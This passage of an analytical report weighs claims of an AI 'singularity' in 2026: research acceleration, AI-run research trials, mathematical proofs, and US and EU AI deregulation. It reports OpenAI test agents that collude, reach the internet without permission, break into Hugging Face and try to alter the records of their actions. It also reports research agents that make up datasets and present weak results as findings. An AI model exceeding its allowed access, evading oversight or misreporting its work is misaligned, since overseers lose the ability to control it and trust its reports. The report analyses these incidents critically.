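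Cunningham and colleagues ask whether such gains would keep progress accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration". It requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1:

1. **The return to research effort.** This is r from the growth model. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so they set it at 1.
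2. **The gain in research effort from each ECI point.** Nobody has measured this, so they solve for it.
3. **The gain in capability from more efficient algorithms.** Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points, which comes to 6.5 in the units of their model.

The second number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point. To estimate it, they use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. They conclude that AI progress could not yet sustain its own acceleration, though the gain per point has probably been rising.

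The margin is smaller than it looks. If r is 1.39, the average that Chan and colleagues used, the threshold drops to 11 percent. If r is 1.9, the highest of the central estimates, the threshold is 8 percent and AI has already crossed it. But Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and that gain applies only to labour. If researchers account for a third of the cost, the 9 percent per point falls to about 3.

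Their paper appeared in September, before METR's data. The later polls suggest that productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model. Taken at face value, that gain exceeds 15 percent per point if the two models are less than about five points apart. After the same correction for cost shares, it exceeds that rate only if they are less than two points apart. The new data therefore suggest that the threshold is closer, but they do not show that anyone has reached it.

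METR's finding doesn't contradict this conclusion. Anthropic's progress sped up while its supply of computing power was still growing, and a feedback loop can add to the pace then even if it would fade without that growth. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose argument Noahpinion summarises, accept that AI progress has accelerated but point out that each unit of it costs more than the last. METR saw no significant bottleneck ahead for Anthropic, but the company redacted that analysis too.

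### When agents do the research alone

Most tests of AI research ask an agent to raise a known score, such as how fast a small model trains. Real research also involves choosing what to test and recognising when an approach has failed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this broader kind of work. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and web access. The two papers' authors then graded the results like conference submissions.

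The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started well, with ideas close to the authors' own, but abandoned them after testing them on small datasets, some of which the agents had made up. They then presented the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers never accepted a draft, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

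Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the submissions, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kapoor and Narayanan, who regard AI as a normal technology, are among the co-authors, although they didn't grade the papers. The agents had six days for work that took people months, but lack of time didn't hold them back. They stopped hours early, having spent less than half of their model budget, with papers that failed their own standards.

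Other AI-written papers have passed peer review, including one at a workshop of a major conference in 2025. Kirgis and colleagues give two reasons to discount these acceptances. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and publicise only the one that gets in. Kirgis and colleagues' own tests, which they call shadow evaluations, are better evidence about the quality of a single piece of research, but they are already dated because Anthropic has since trained several stronger models.

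AI researchers had predicted the agents' weakness. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, which is close to what went wrong in the shadow evaluations. Eleven of the 25 mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.

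Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to take part in a study, and 25 did. Those at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers see unreleased systems and have watched earlier objections fail. But people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join such companies, which need to impress investors. The sample was small and wasn't random, so it can't show which view is more common. It is more useful as a record of what participants said in advance would change their minds. One suggested watching for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff now report more than that, though this participant probably had stronger proof in mind than self-reports.

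### What the mathematics shows

The most impressive results of autumn 2026 came from mathematics.

| Result | Source | State of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes equations, September | OpenAI | A computer-checkable version exists; the prize-giving institute calls the problem apparently settled but is still evaluating the work |
| 722 manuscripts, October | OpenAI | Three withdrawn; many of the rest have computer-checkable versions, but not all |
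| Riemann hypothesis, November | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude | Several computer checks passed; independent mathematicians consider it almost certainly valid |
| VP ≠ VNP, November | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | Claimed proofs |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down, in finite time. OpenAI produced a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Li and colleagues point out that the proof doesn't settle whether this can happen without an outside force. According to Klainerman, as many as 10,000 agents worked on the problem, using many millions of dollars' worth of computing.

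The three withdrawn manuscripts are only 0.4 percent of the October release, but that figure includes only mistakes found within a day, so it isn't the error rate. The maintainers warn that some results without a computer-checkable version could have problems. VP ≠ VNP is a 47-year-old conjecture that some formulas are inherently much harder to compute than others. The two companies posted their rival proofs of it five hours apart, as Bauschard (2026) recounts in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*.

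The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, sees AI's progress in mathematics as a preview of its progress in AI research. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a famous problem in 88 hours. He thinks AI research, like mathematics, contains many results within reach of anyone persistent and capable enough. He now expects AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away.

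Klainerman accepts that many of the proofs are correct but denies that they show AI inventing new concepts. His example is the general fifth-degree equation. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no formula built from ordinary arithmetic and roots can solve it. Évariste Galois then explained why, using the symmetries of the solutions, and his explanation changed algebra. On Klainerman's argument, AI could produce any number of proofs like Abel's without ever producing a theory like Galois's.

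This is a good reason not to infer general superintelligence from the proofs. It is a weaker reason to doubt Patel, because AI research may not need new theories. A bigger problem for him is that checking an idea for training a better model, unlike checking a proof, may require an expensive experiment. The agents in the shadow evaluations also did badly where success was a matter of judgment. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect any self-sustaining acceleration to come first in narrow abilities that are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics.

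### Control after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran about 1,200 AI agents on tests of hacking ability, each supposedly isolated from the others. The agents found a way to communicate, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Chan and colleagues use the incident to illustrate how people could lose control of AI, because the agents acted together outside the limits people had set.

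The same events can look like a security failure. People had told the agents to hack, so their hacking isn't surprising, and adequate barriers would have kept them in. A test that rewards breaking into systems may also reveal little about how the same models behave during ordinary work. On this reading, OpenAI needed to isolate the agents better, as a laboratory should with anything dangerous.

Weak barriers explain how the agents got out, but not why they tried to alter the records. That attempt supports the first reading, since people rely on such records to supervise AI. But under either reading, the incident was not the loss of control that would count as a singularity. Chan and colleagues describe agents that keep running beyond their operators' reach as a danger from more capable systems, not as something that happened in July. The incident is evidence that control can fail temporarily,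 and that developers may not know their barriers are inadequate until that happens.

### Jobs and output

Outside the AI companies, the effects are much harder to find. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had had no impact on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over the next three. Together, these forecasts imply about 0.6 percent fewer workers, which is a small change for a technology said to surpass people.

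Executives may not notice gains that are spread thinly across a firm, and most of the three years passed before the strongest models came out. Output figures also leave out benefits that people get free or cheaply. One study found that chatbots are worth considerably more to their users than AI companies earn from them. Those companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but they pay for most of their research with investors' money, so their spending reflects investors' expectations of AI more than its effect on the economy so far.

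This evidence doesn't rule out rapid acceleration inside a few companies, but it counts against the claim that AI has already transformed economic life.

### Scoring the meanings of "singularity"

Besides the older meanings, the table includes two claims from the present debate: that AI now helps to improve AI, and that superintelligence exists.

| Meaning | Score | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps to build better AI | Met | AI writes most of Anthropic's code and leads about a quarter of its R&D |
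| Intelligence explosion | Not met | Progress at one company has roughly doubled in pace |
| Mathematical singularity | Not measurable | No finite record can establish one |
| Superintelligence | Not met | Agents failed at research that human experts can do |
| Limit on prediction | Partly met | Recent forecasts of AI progress have failed, but there is little sign of this elsewhere |
| Loss of human control | Not met | Agents escaped their limits in July, but people can still stop AI |
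| Accelerating change | Met | True long before AI, so it reveals nothing about 2026 |
| Merging with machines | Partly met | People with AI do what nobody did unaided, but the two remain separate |

The score for an intelligence explosion is the most likely to change. METR estimates that Anthropic made about two years' progress in one. The term describes a break with the steady progress of the past, and a doubling at one company is a modest break, although it could count as fitting years of progress into months if twelve months qualifies. If the pace doubled again within a year and AI was clearly the cause, "partly met" would be the fairer score.

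Prediction has become harder mainly within AI. According to TheZvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Patel changed his forecast by years within a few months. At Vinge's limit, ordinary forecasts about the economy or daily life would fail too, but the executives' modest expectations suggest that most businesses still plan as if those forecasts will hold.

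Control over AI development as a whole is harder to judge than control over a single system, because nobody has tried to stop all of it. People can at least slow parts of it. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. This is some evidence against Vinge's view that the race can't be halted, though delaying buildings is far easier than getting every company and country to stop.

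## Which AI rules have governments loosened, and on what stated grounds?

Governments repealed, blocked or postponed AI rules in 2025 and 2026, while company heads were announcing the singularity. US officials usually argued that America must win the AI race, and EU officials that the technical standards weren't ready. Neither group wrote that superintelligence had arrived or that it never would, so the legal texts give little support for the idea that the announcements led governments to loosen the rules.

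Deregulation means repealing, blocking, weakening or postponing binding rules. Several of the best-known American steps weren't deregulation, because there was no binding rule to loosen.

### The 2023 order and its replacement

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, an instruction to federal agencies on the safe and trustworthy development of AI. It used a 1950 defence production law to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, an annotated copy of part of the federal code, traces the revocation to section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, which lists many Biden orders that Trump cancelled together. It includes no separate reason for cancelling this one.

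Trump gave his reasons three days later in Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order made it national policy to keep and extend the country's "global AI dominance", for the sake of national security, a competitive economy and people's well-being. Trump told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy. Agencies that couldn't finish this immediately had to grant every available exemption in the meantime. The budget office had 60 days to rewrite two memos on how the government uses and buys AI.

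The revocation is the clearest American case of deregulation, because it ended a duty that companies already had. But the replacement order contains no forecast about AI. It aims to keep the United States ahead in AI, whatever AI turns out to be. It uses the definition of AI in an existing statute, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by people, including both spam filters and Claude.

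### The Action Plan

Order 14179 also called for a plan within 180 days, which the White House published on 23 July as *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan describes AI as "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" and recommends that agencies find and repeal regulations that hinder it. It also recommends that agencies consider a state's AI laws before giving the state AI-related funding, and that data centres get faster environmental approval.

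A plan of this kind repeals nothing until an agency acts on it. One recommendation was that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, review its existing orders against companies and try to set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December 2025 the FTC set aside an order it had imposed a year earlier on Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. This was a small loosening of a binding rule.

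America's AI Action Plan predicts that AI will bring an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once". It quotes Vice President JD Vance, who said in Paris that onerous regulation would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". It also says that the inner workings of the most advanced systems are poorly understood and that their behaviour can be hard to predict, and it recommends research on how to control them. Other passages come close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as normal technology. They describe slow adoption by large organisations as the main obstacle to AI's benefits and predict that AI will complement workers instead of replacing them.

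It is therefore hard to find one belief about AI's future behind the plan. On the day it came out, Pethokoukis (2025), in *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient*, credited it with honesty about being a policy for competing with other countries, not a guide to a world with superintelligence. The plan's treatment of export controls supports his reading. It called for loosening rules that slow American companies, but also for stricter enforcement of the limits on selling AI chips abroad, which slow their rivals. That combination makes sense if the aim is to win a race, but not if the objection is to regulation as such.

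### The attempts to stop state laws

The United States has little federal law on AI, so most new rules come from the states. Congress can override, or "preempt," those rules by passing a national law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate's version tied states' federal broadband funding to compliance, according to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*. Technology companies had argued that differing state laws would be hard to comply with. Advocates for states' rights and for children's online safety replied that the moratorium would harm consumers.

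Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate's commerce committee, tried to save the moratorium with compromise language but failed, according to Construction Dive. On 1 July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill, so it never blocked any state law. It would have lasted until 2035, further ahead than almost anyone in this debate claims to be able to forecast AI. But its supporters' main argument was about the cost of complying with many laws at once, which exists whether or not superintelligence arrives in the meantime.

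A second attempt, as part of the annual defence bill, failed that December. A few days later, on 11 December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A president can't repeal a state's law, so the order works indirectly:

- The Justice Department had to set up a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
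- The Commerce Department had to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States with a law on the list lose access to part of their remaining broadband money, as far as federal law allows, and agencies may attach similar conditions to other grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override state ones.
- The FTC had to explain when its ban on deceiving consumers overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.
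- The president's advisers had to draft a preemption law for Congress to consider.

All of these duties fall on federal officials. State laws stay in force until a court strikes them down, Congress overrides them or the state gives way to avoid losing money. New York's law on advanced AI models, for example, was still due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

The order also bars the draft law from overriding lawful state rules on child safety, most aspects of data centres, and how states buy and use AI themselves. Safety rules for the most advanced models are not on that list, although officials may add other topics. California had enacted a safety law for these models, SB 53, only a few months earlier (Arroyo, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*).

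Two of Trump's reasons concern AI as a technology. He said that "we remain in the earliest days of this technological revolution" and that America is racing adversaries for supremacy in it. His other three reasons concern state laws. He said that fifty different sets of rules burden companies, especially start-ups, and that some state laws reach beyond the state's own borders. He also claimed that some states make developers build ideological bias into their models, and suggested that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force a model to give false answers. These three complaints do not depend on whether AI keeps improving.

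### Voluntary tests for new models

By the summer of 2026 the Trump administration had begun to voice concern about what advanced AI could do to computer security. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), signed on 2 June, Trump acknowledged that advanced AI raises new national security considerations but still refused to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

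The order sets up secret tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the models go to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

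Companies can decline to take part, and a separate clause bars officials from using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence, permit or advance approval. Congress could still require one by law. Cutting the draft's 90-day period to 30 days wasn't deregulation, because the draft never bound anyone. The administration declined to make a binding rule even though it had just said the risk was real.

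### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The argument intensified in September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke out of their limits. Axios reported mid-month that Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". On 29 September, according to the Associated Press, he vowed never to "stifle" AI, much as he had in the June order.

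That same day he and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The document is one page long and describes four layers of oversight:

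1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and in use. This includes dangers from hacking, biology and chemistry, and controls to keep the models from breaking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
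4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the day's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Each company can choose its own auditor because the Accord doesn't establish a common one or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The four layers also set no level of danger at which a company must hold a model back. If a signatory only pretended to hire an auditor, the FTC might be able to punish it for deceiving the public, though under a much older law.

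The signatories wrote, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. The Accord loosened no rule, and its public demands on companies go further than those in any of Trump's earlier orders. Whether it delays a binding law or prepares the way for one depends on what Congress does next.

Trump also signed an order that day telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, treats this as a relabelling, which fits the order, since it applies the new name to everything agencies used to call AI. Trump went further at the signing, saying that the technology is "extreme intelligence" and deserves a better name. A White House spokesperson, Liz Huston, later said the new name reflects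 "the full promise and opportunities of this technology", which falls short of claiming that superintelligence has arrived, according to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026).

The order gave officials 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition of SI. The definition could matter more than the new name because it could determine what a future law covers. A definition as broad as the old one for AI would cover almost every software company, while one as strict as Genewein and colleagues' standard, under which a superintelligence must outperform whole organisations of experts, would cover no existing system.

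On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer who once ran the agency that regulates securities and has no background in technology, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). The other leaders are FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

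The Force is meant to coordinate the government's work on AI so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", as Trump wrote in a post reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). It will also review how agencies learn about AI-related hacks and other failures, and recommend better ways to respond. Its charter directs it towards powers the government already has, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. It can't impose duties on companies. Its main product will be a report on AI's risks and opportunities and the role the federal government should play. Clayton said the Force had 120 days to write it, which would make it due around 1 February 2027.

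Christoph (2026) reported in *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* that the Force first met in mid-October. On 5 November the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force of its own. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists its jobs, which include setting priorities for prosecuting people who misuse AI and advising on laws that promote "SI innovation without burdensome regulation". The new task force also takes over the work of the department's earlier AI task force, which the attorney general had announced on 9 January 2026, within the 30 days that the December order allowed. The campaign against state AI laws therefore continues under a task force named after superintelligence, although the campaign's legal arguments do not concern superintelligence.

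Democrats won majorities in Congress in November, and Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that they will investigate the AI companies. The new Congress convenes in January, so the task force's report will probably reach a Congress less friendly to the president than the one that rejected the moratorium.

### The European postponement

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 was designed to take effect in stages. Its most detailed duties apply to two kinds of "high-risk" systems. The first is AI used for sensitive decisions, such as choosing job applicants or judging who gets a loan, and the second is AI built into products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. Before selling either kind, a company has to manage the system's risks, document how it works and make sure people can oversee it.

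The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones these duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), six days before the first group's duties would have started to apply.

| High-risk AI | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
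| Parts of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The Commission's main reason was that preparations were running late. Companies were supposed to show compliance by following technical standards that weren't finished, and some countries hadn't yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission argued that applying the duties on time would make compliance needlessly expensive. It also presented the change as part of a wider effort to simplify European law and make European companies more competitive.

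The Omnibus is deregulation, since it postpones binding rules, but the Commission's case for it doesn't depend on how soon superintelligence comes. In May 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that AI was expected to approach human reasoning the following year, when people had once thought this would take until about 2050. That forecast could be used to argue for hurrying the AI Act or for delaying it, and the case for the Omnibus doesn't rely on it.

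Many of the Act's other rules stayed in force. Its bans on practices such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour have applied since February 2025. The Omnibus also added bans on using AI to make intimate images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse, which apply from 2 December 2026. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and those with the most powerful models must assess and reduce very large-scale risks, including a loss of human control. The European Union therefore postponed its rules for hiring programs but kept its rules for models that might start an intelligence explosion. The United States had done almost the reverse in January 2025, when it ended the duty to report on the most powerful models and left its ordinary laws on hiring and lending in place.

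### What officials assumed about AI

People often cite four beliefs to explain why governments have deregulated AI: that it is ordinary software, that there is a race to win, that fears of a rapid takeoff have proved wrong, and that superintelligence is arriving. Only the race appears regularly in the official texts.

| Stated ground | Who gave it, and where | Rules loosened on that ground |
|---|---|---|
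| A race must be won | Trump and his advisers, in the 2025 orders and the Action Plan | The 2023 order and the rules made under it; state laws, if the December order succeeds |
| AI is at an early stage | The same, in the Action Plan and the December order | The same state laws |
| Existing law can deal with misuse | Trump, in defence of his policy | None; a reason to make no new rules |
| Fears of rapid takeoff were wrong | David Sacks, in a post | None directly |
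| Superintelligence is arriving | Trump, when he renamed AI | None |
| Standards are late and compliance is costly | The European Commission, for the Omnibus | High-risk duties, until 2027 and 2028 |

The race argument has three versions. The Action Plan says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. The same argument could apply to telephones or aircraft, so it requires no belief about superintelligence. Trump went further at the Accord's signing, saying that "Whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there will probably be no second place. Clayton's version lies between these two. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" because coming second would increase the dangers from America's adversaries, while being first would help the country deal with them.

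Trump's version makes most sense if the leader in AI can pull so far ahead that nobody ever catches up. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the president's first AI czar and signed the introduction to the Action Plan, had said that something close to this was not happening. In August 2025, about two weeks after the plan came out, he posted that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He described them as predictions that the leading model would improve itself, leave the others behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, the top models performed at similar levels and kept overtaking one another. He added that this could change.

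The post is the clearest case of an American official linking a relaxed view of AI to a failed forecast. It appeared after the Action Plan was published. Sacks may well have held the same view while he was working on the plan and the December order, but neither document states it, and the government didn't adopt it as a finding.

No American text states that AI is ordinary software either. The closest is Trump's argument, reported by Khaleej Times, that federal law enforcement can deal with bad actors who misuse AI. This argument treats AI as a tool and assumes the danger comes from the person using it. The June order takes the same approach when it directs prosecutors to pursue anyone who uses AI to break into computers, as does the Justice Department's task force. This approach doesn't fit the agents that attacked Hugging Face very well, because they exceeded limits set by their own developer.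 The Accord's first layer does address that kind of failure, but only through a promise.

The claim that AI is at an "early stage" is the vaguest of the stated grounds. Trump wrote in December 2025 that the AI revolution was in its earliest days, and less than ten months later he told agencies to call the technology Super Intelligence. The two statements don't contradict each other, since a revolution can be young and still move very fast. Someone could therefore have signed the December order whether they believed superintelligence was two years away or fifty.

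## Does any belief about timing justify deregulation?

People who agree about how fast AI is moving often want opposite things from governments. In September 2026, the month Trump renamed AI "Super Intelligence" and vowed never to stifle it, Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies on how fast to advance, and cooperation between countries. Altman agreed with him and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. AI company employees also asked for pacing in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Altman and Musk had both already said that the singularity had begun, but they evidently didn't see this as a reason to speed up.

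Amodei had made similar appeals before. In January he warned that superhuman AI could do civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. He thought the first step should be a law requiring frontier AI companies to be open about their practices, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he complains that political institutions act too slowly, comparing them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Someone else could conclude from the same slowness that these institutions shouldn't try to regulate AI.

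Altman's requests about regulation have changed a good deal. In 2023 he proposed licences for future models but not for existing ones, as *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) recounts. In May 2025 he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" (quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri, 2025). Sixteen months later he wanted to pace frontier AI development. OpenAI was already advertising AI of unprecedented power in 2023, so a new forecast is unlikely to explain all of the change.

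People who expect slow progress don't all want deregulation either. Narayanan and Kapoor think superintelligence is an incoherent idea, yet in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute they favour transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents, and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers.

A belief about when superintelligent AI arrives therefore supports a policy only when combined with a claim about what rules do. To justify deregulation, someone could add that things will go well without rules, that rules can't change the outcome, or that rules do more harm than good. People can believe or doubt any of these claims regardless of the date they expect.

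### If it has already arrived

The argument from arrival runs as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is here, or nobody can stop it from coming.
2. Rules can't change where it leads.
3. Rules can still delay its benefits, such as new medicines.
4. So governments should remove them.

No official text contains the whole argument. Trump came closest to making it, but he didn't give AI's new name as a reason not to stifle the technology. The best-known source for step 2 is Vinge's view that nobody can halt the race.

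Vinge's point is only about whether the technology will come, which is far from enough to support step 2. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, discussed the history of cars in *Superintelligence*, a late 2025 debate on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Cars arrived and killed people, and governments later made them safer by requiring seat belts and speed limits, without having to ban them. Regulation of most technologies begins after they arrive.

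Steps 2 and 3 are also hard to believe together. If rules are too weak to affect where AI leads, it would be odd if they were strong enough to hold back the medicines it could help develop. A defender could reply that rules restrain careful companies at home but not reckless ones abroad, so they block good uses without preventing the dangers. That may be true of some rules, but requiring a company to report when its agents had broken into someone else's computers would hardly delay a medicine.

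The argument wouldn't need step 2 if AI were going to turn out well by itself. But that depends on Good's condition that the machine be docile, and after the attack on Hugging Face, governments can't assume it will be.

### If it is far off or impossible

Someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away can argue like this:

1. Superintelligence is far off, or the idea makes no sense.
2. Rules against it therefore prevent no harm for the foreseeable future.
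3. They still burden people who write ordinary software.
4. So governments should drop them.

O'Shaughnessy, then a visiting fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, supplied most of the premises in 2023. He argued that requiring a licence to train an advanced model would make it harder for small firms and open-source developers to compete with large companies. He also thought that worrying about superintelligence led to lighter scrutiny of the products companies were already selling. The voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated that year applied only to models more powerful than any then in use. Some of his evidence is now out of date. He cited self-driving vehicles as an investment that had yet to pay off, but driverless taxis now carry passengers.

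Legislatures fairly often ban things that don't exist, so it would be a weak objection to a ban on superintelligence that there is none yet to ban. Many countries prohibit human reproductive cloning, which nobody is known to have carried out. Dean Ball, who helped write America's AI Action Plan and was Tegmark's opponent in the debate, has a better objection, that a law has to define what it bans. He guesses that by about 2030 one system will have largely solved mathematics, sped up several sciences, and become better than anyone at programming and legal reasoning, without being especially dangerous. A definition broad enough to cover superintelligence might outlaw that system too.

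Even if all this is right, it is an argument only against rules written for superintelligence. O'Shaughnessy wanted governments to turn to harms that AI was already causing, such as unfair decisions and invasions of privacy. The duties that the European Union postponed in 2026 largely address such harms, since they cover AI used in hiring and lending. Believing that superintelligence is a fantasy is therefore no reason to delay those duties until December 2027.

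Narayanan and Kapoor give a different reason to rewrite such rules. Labeling a whole field such as insurance or hiring high-risk may be a mistake, because work in it ranges from automated decisions about people to harmless tasks such as turning scanned pages into text. This is a sensible complaint about where lawmakers draw the line, and it does not depend on when superintelligence arrives.

### If nobody can know

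Uncertainty leads some people to recommend waiting:

1. Nobody can foresee what AI will do to society.
2. Rules written in ignorance put wrong guesses into law, where they are hard to remove.
3. Courts can deal with harms when they appear, and standards can follow from experience.
4. So governments should wait for actual harms.

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, defended "permissionless innovation" in a 2014 book of that name. This is the principle that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them should first have to make a convincing case that serious harm will follow.

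Ball makes a similar case for AI. He says that someone who had seen today's AI tools five years ago, but nothing of the society that uses them, would probably have guessed that no software engineers were left. Such guesses go wrong because they leave out how people adapt. His example for step 2 is American drug regulation, which developed around trials on large groups of patients. Those trials suit a disease that is much the same in everyone, but cancers differ between patients, and a treatment made for one person fits the system badly. Many of the people who run trials now have an interest in keeping the system as it is.

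Ball concedes that step 3 fails for the worst cases. If somebody used a company's model to start a pandemic, the damages might come to $100 trillion, and the company would go bankrupt long before it had compensated the victims. A company also can't lose more than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit can't deter it from risking damage beyond that amount. He therefore accepts some government action before such harms occur, but prefers to apply it outside the model. For example, firms that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences. That works for a threat that has to pass through a laboratory, but not for an AI agent that breaks into computers, because it doesn't need a supplier that could screen its requests.

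Ball's own change of mind is a good argument against waiting for harms. In early 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic risks from AI, because he doubted that the next models would be much help to someone planning an attack. He said then that a model capable of deliberate reasoning would change his view of the risk. OpenAI released one, o1, around the time the bill was vetoed, and Ball later supported its narrower successor, SB 53. He reconsidered when a capability he had named in advance appeared, without waiting for anyone to die.

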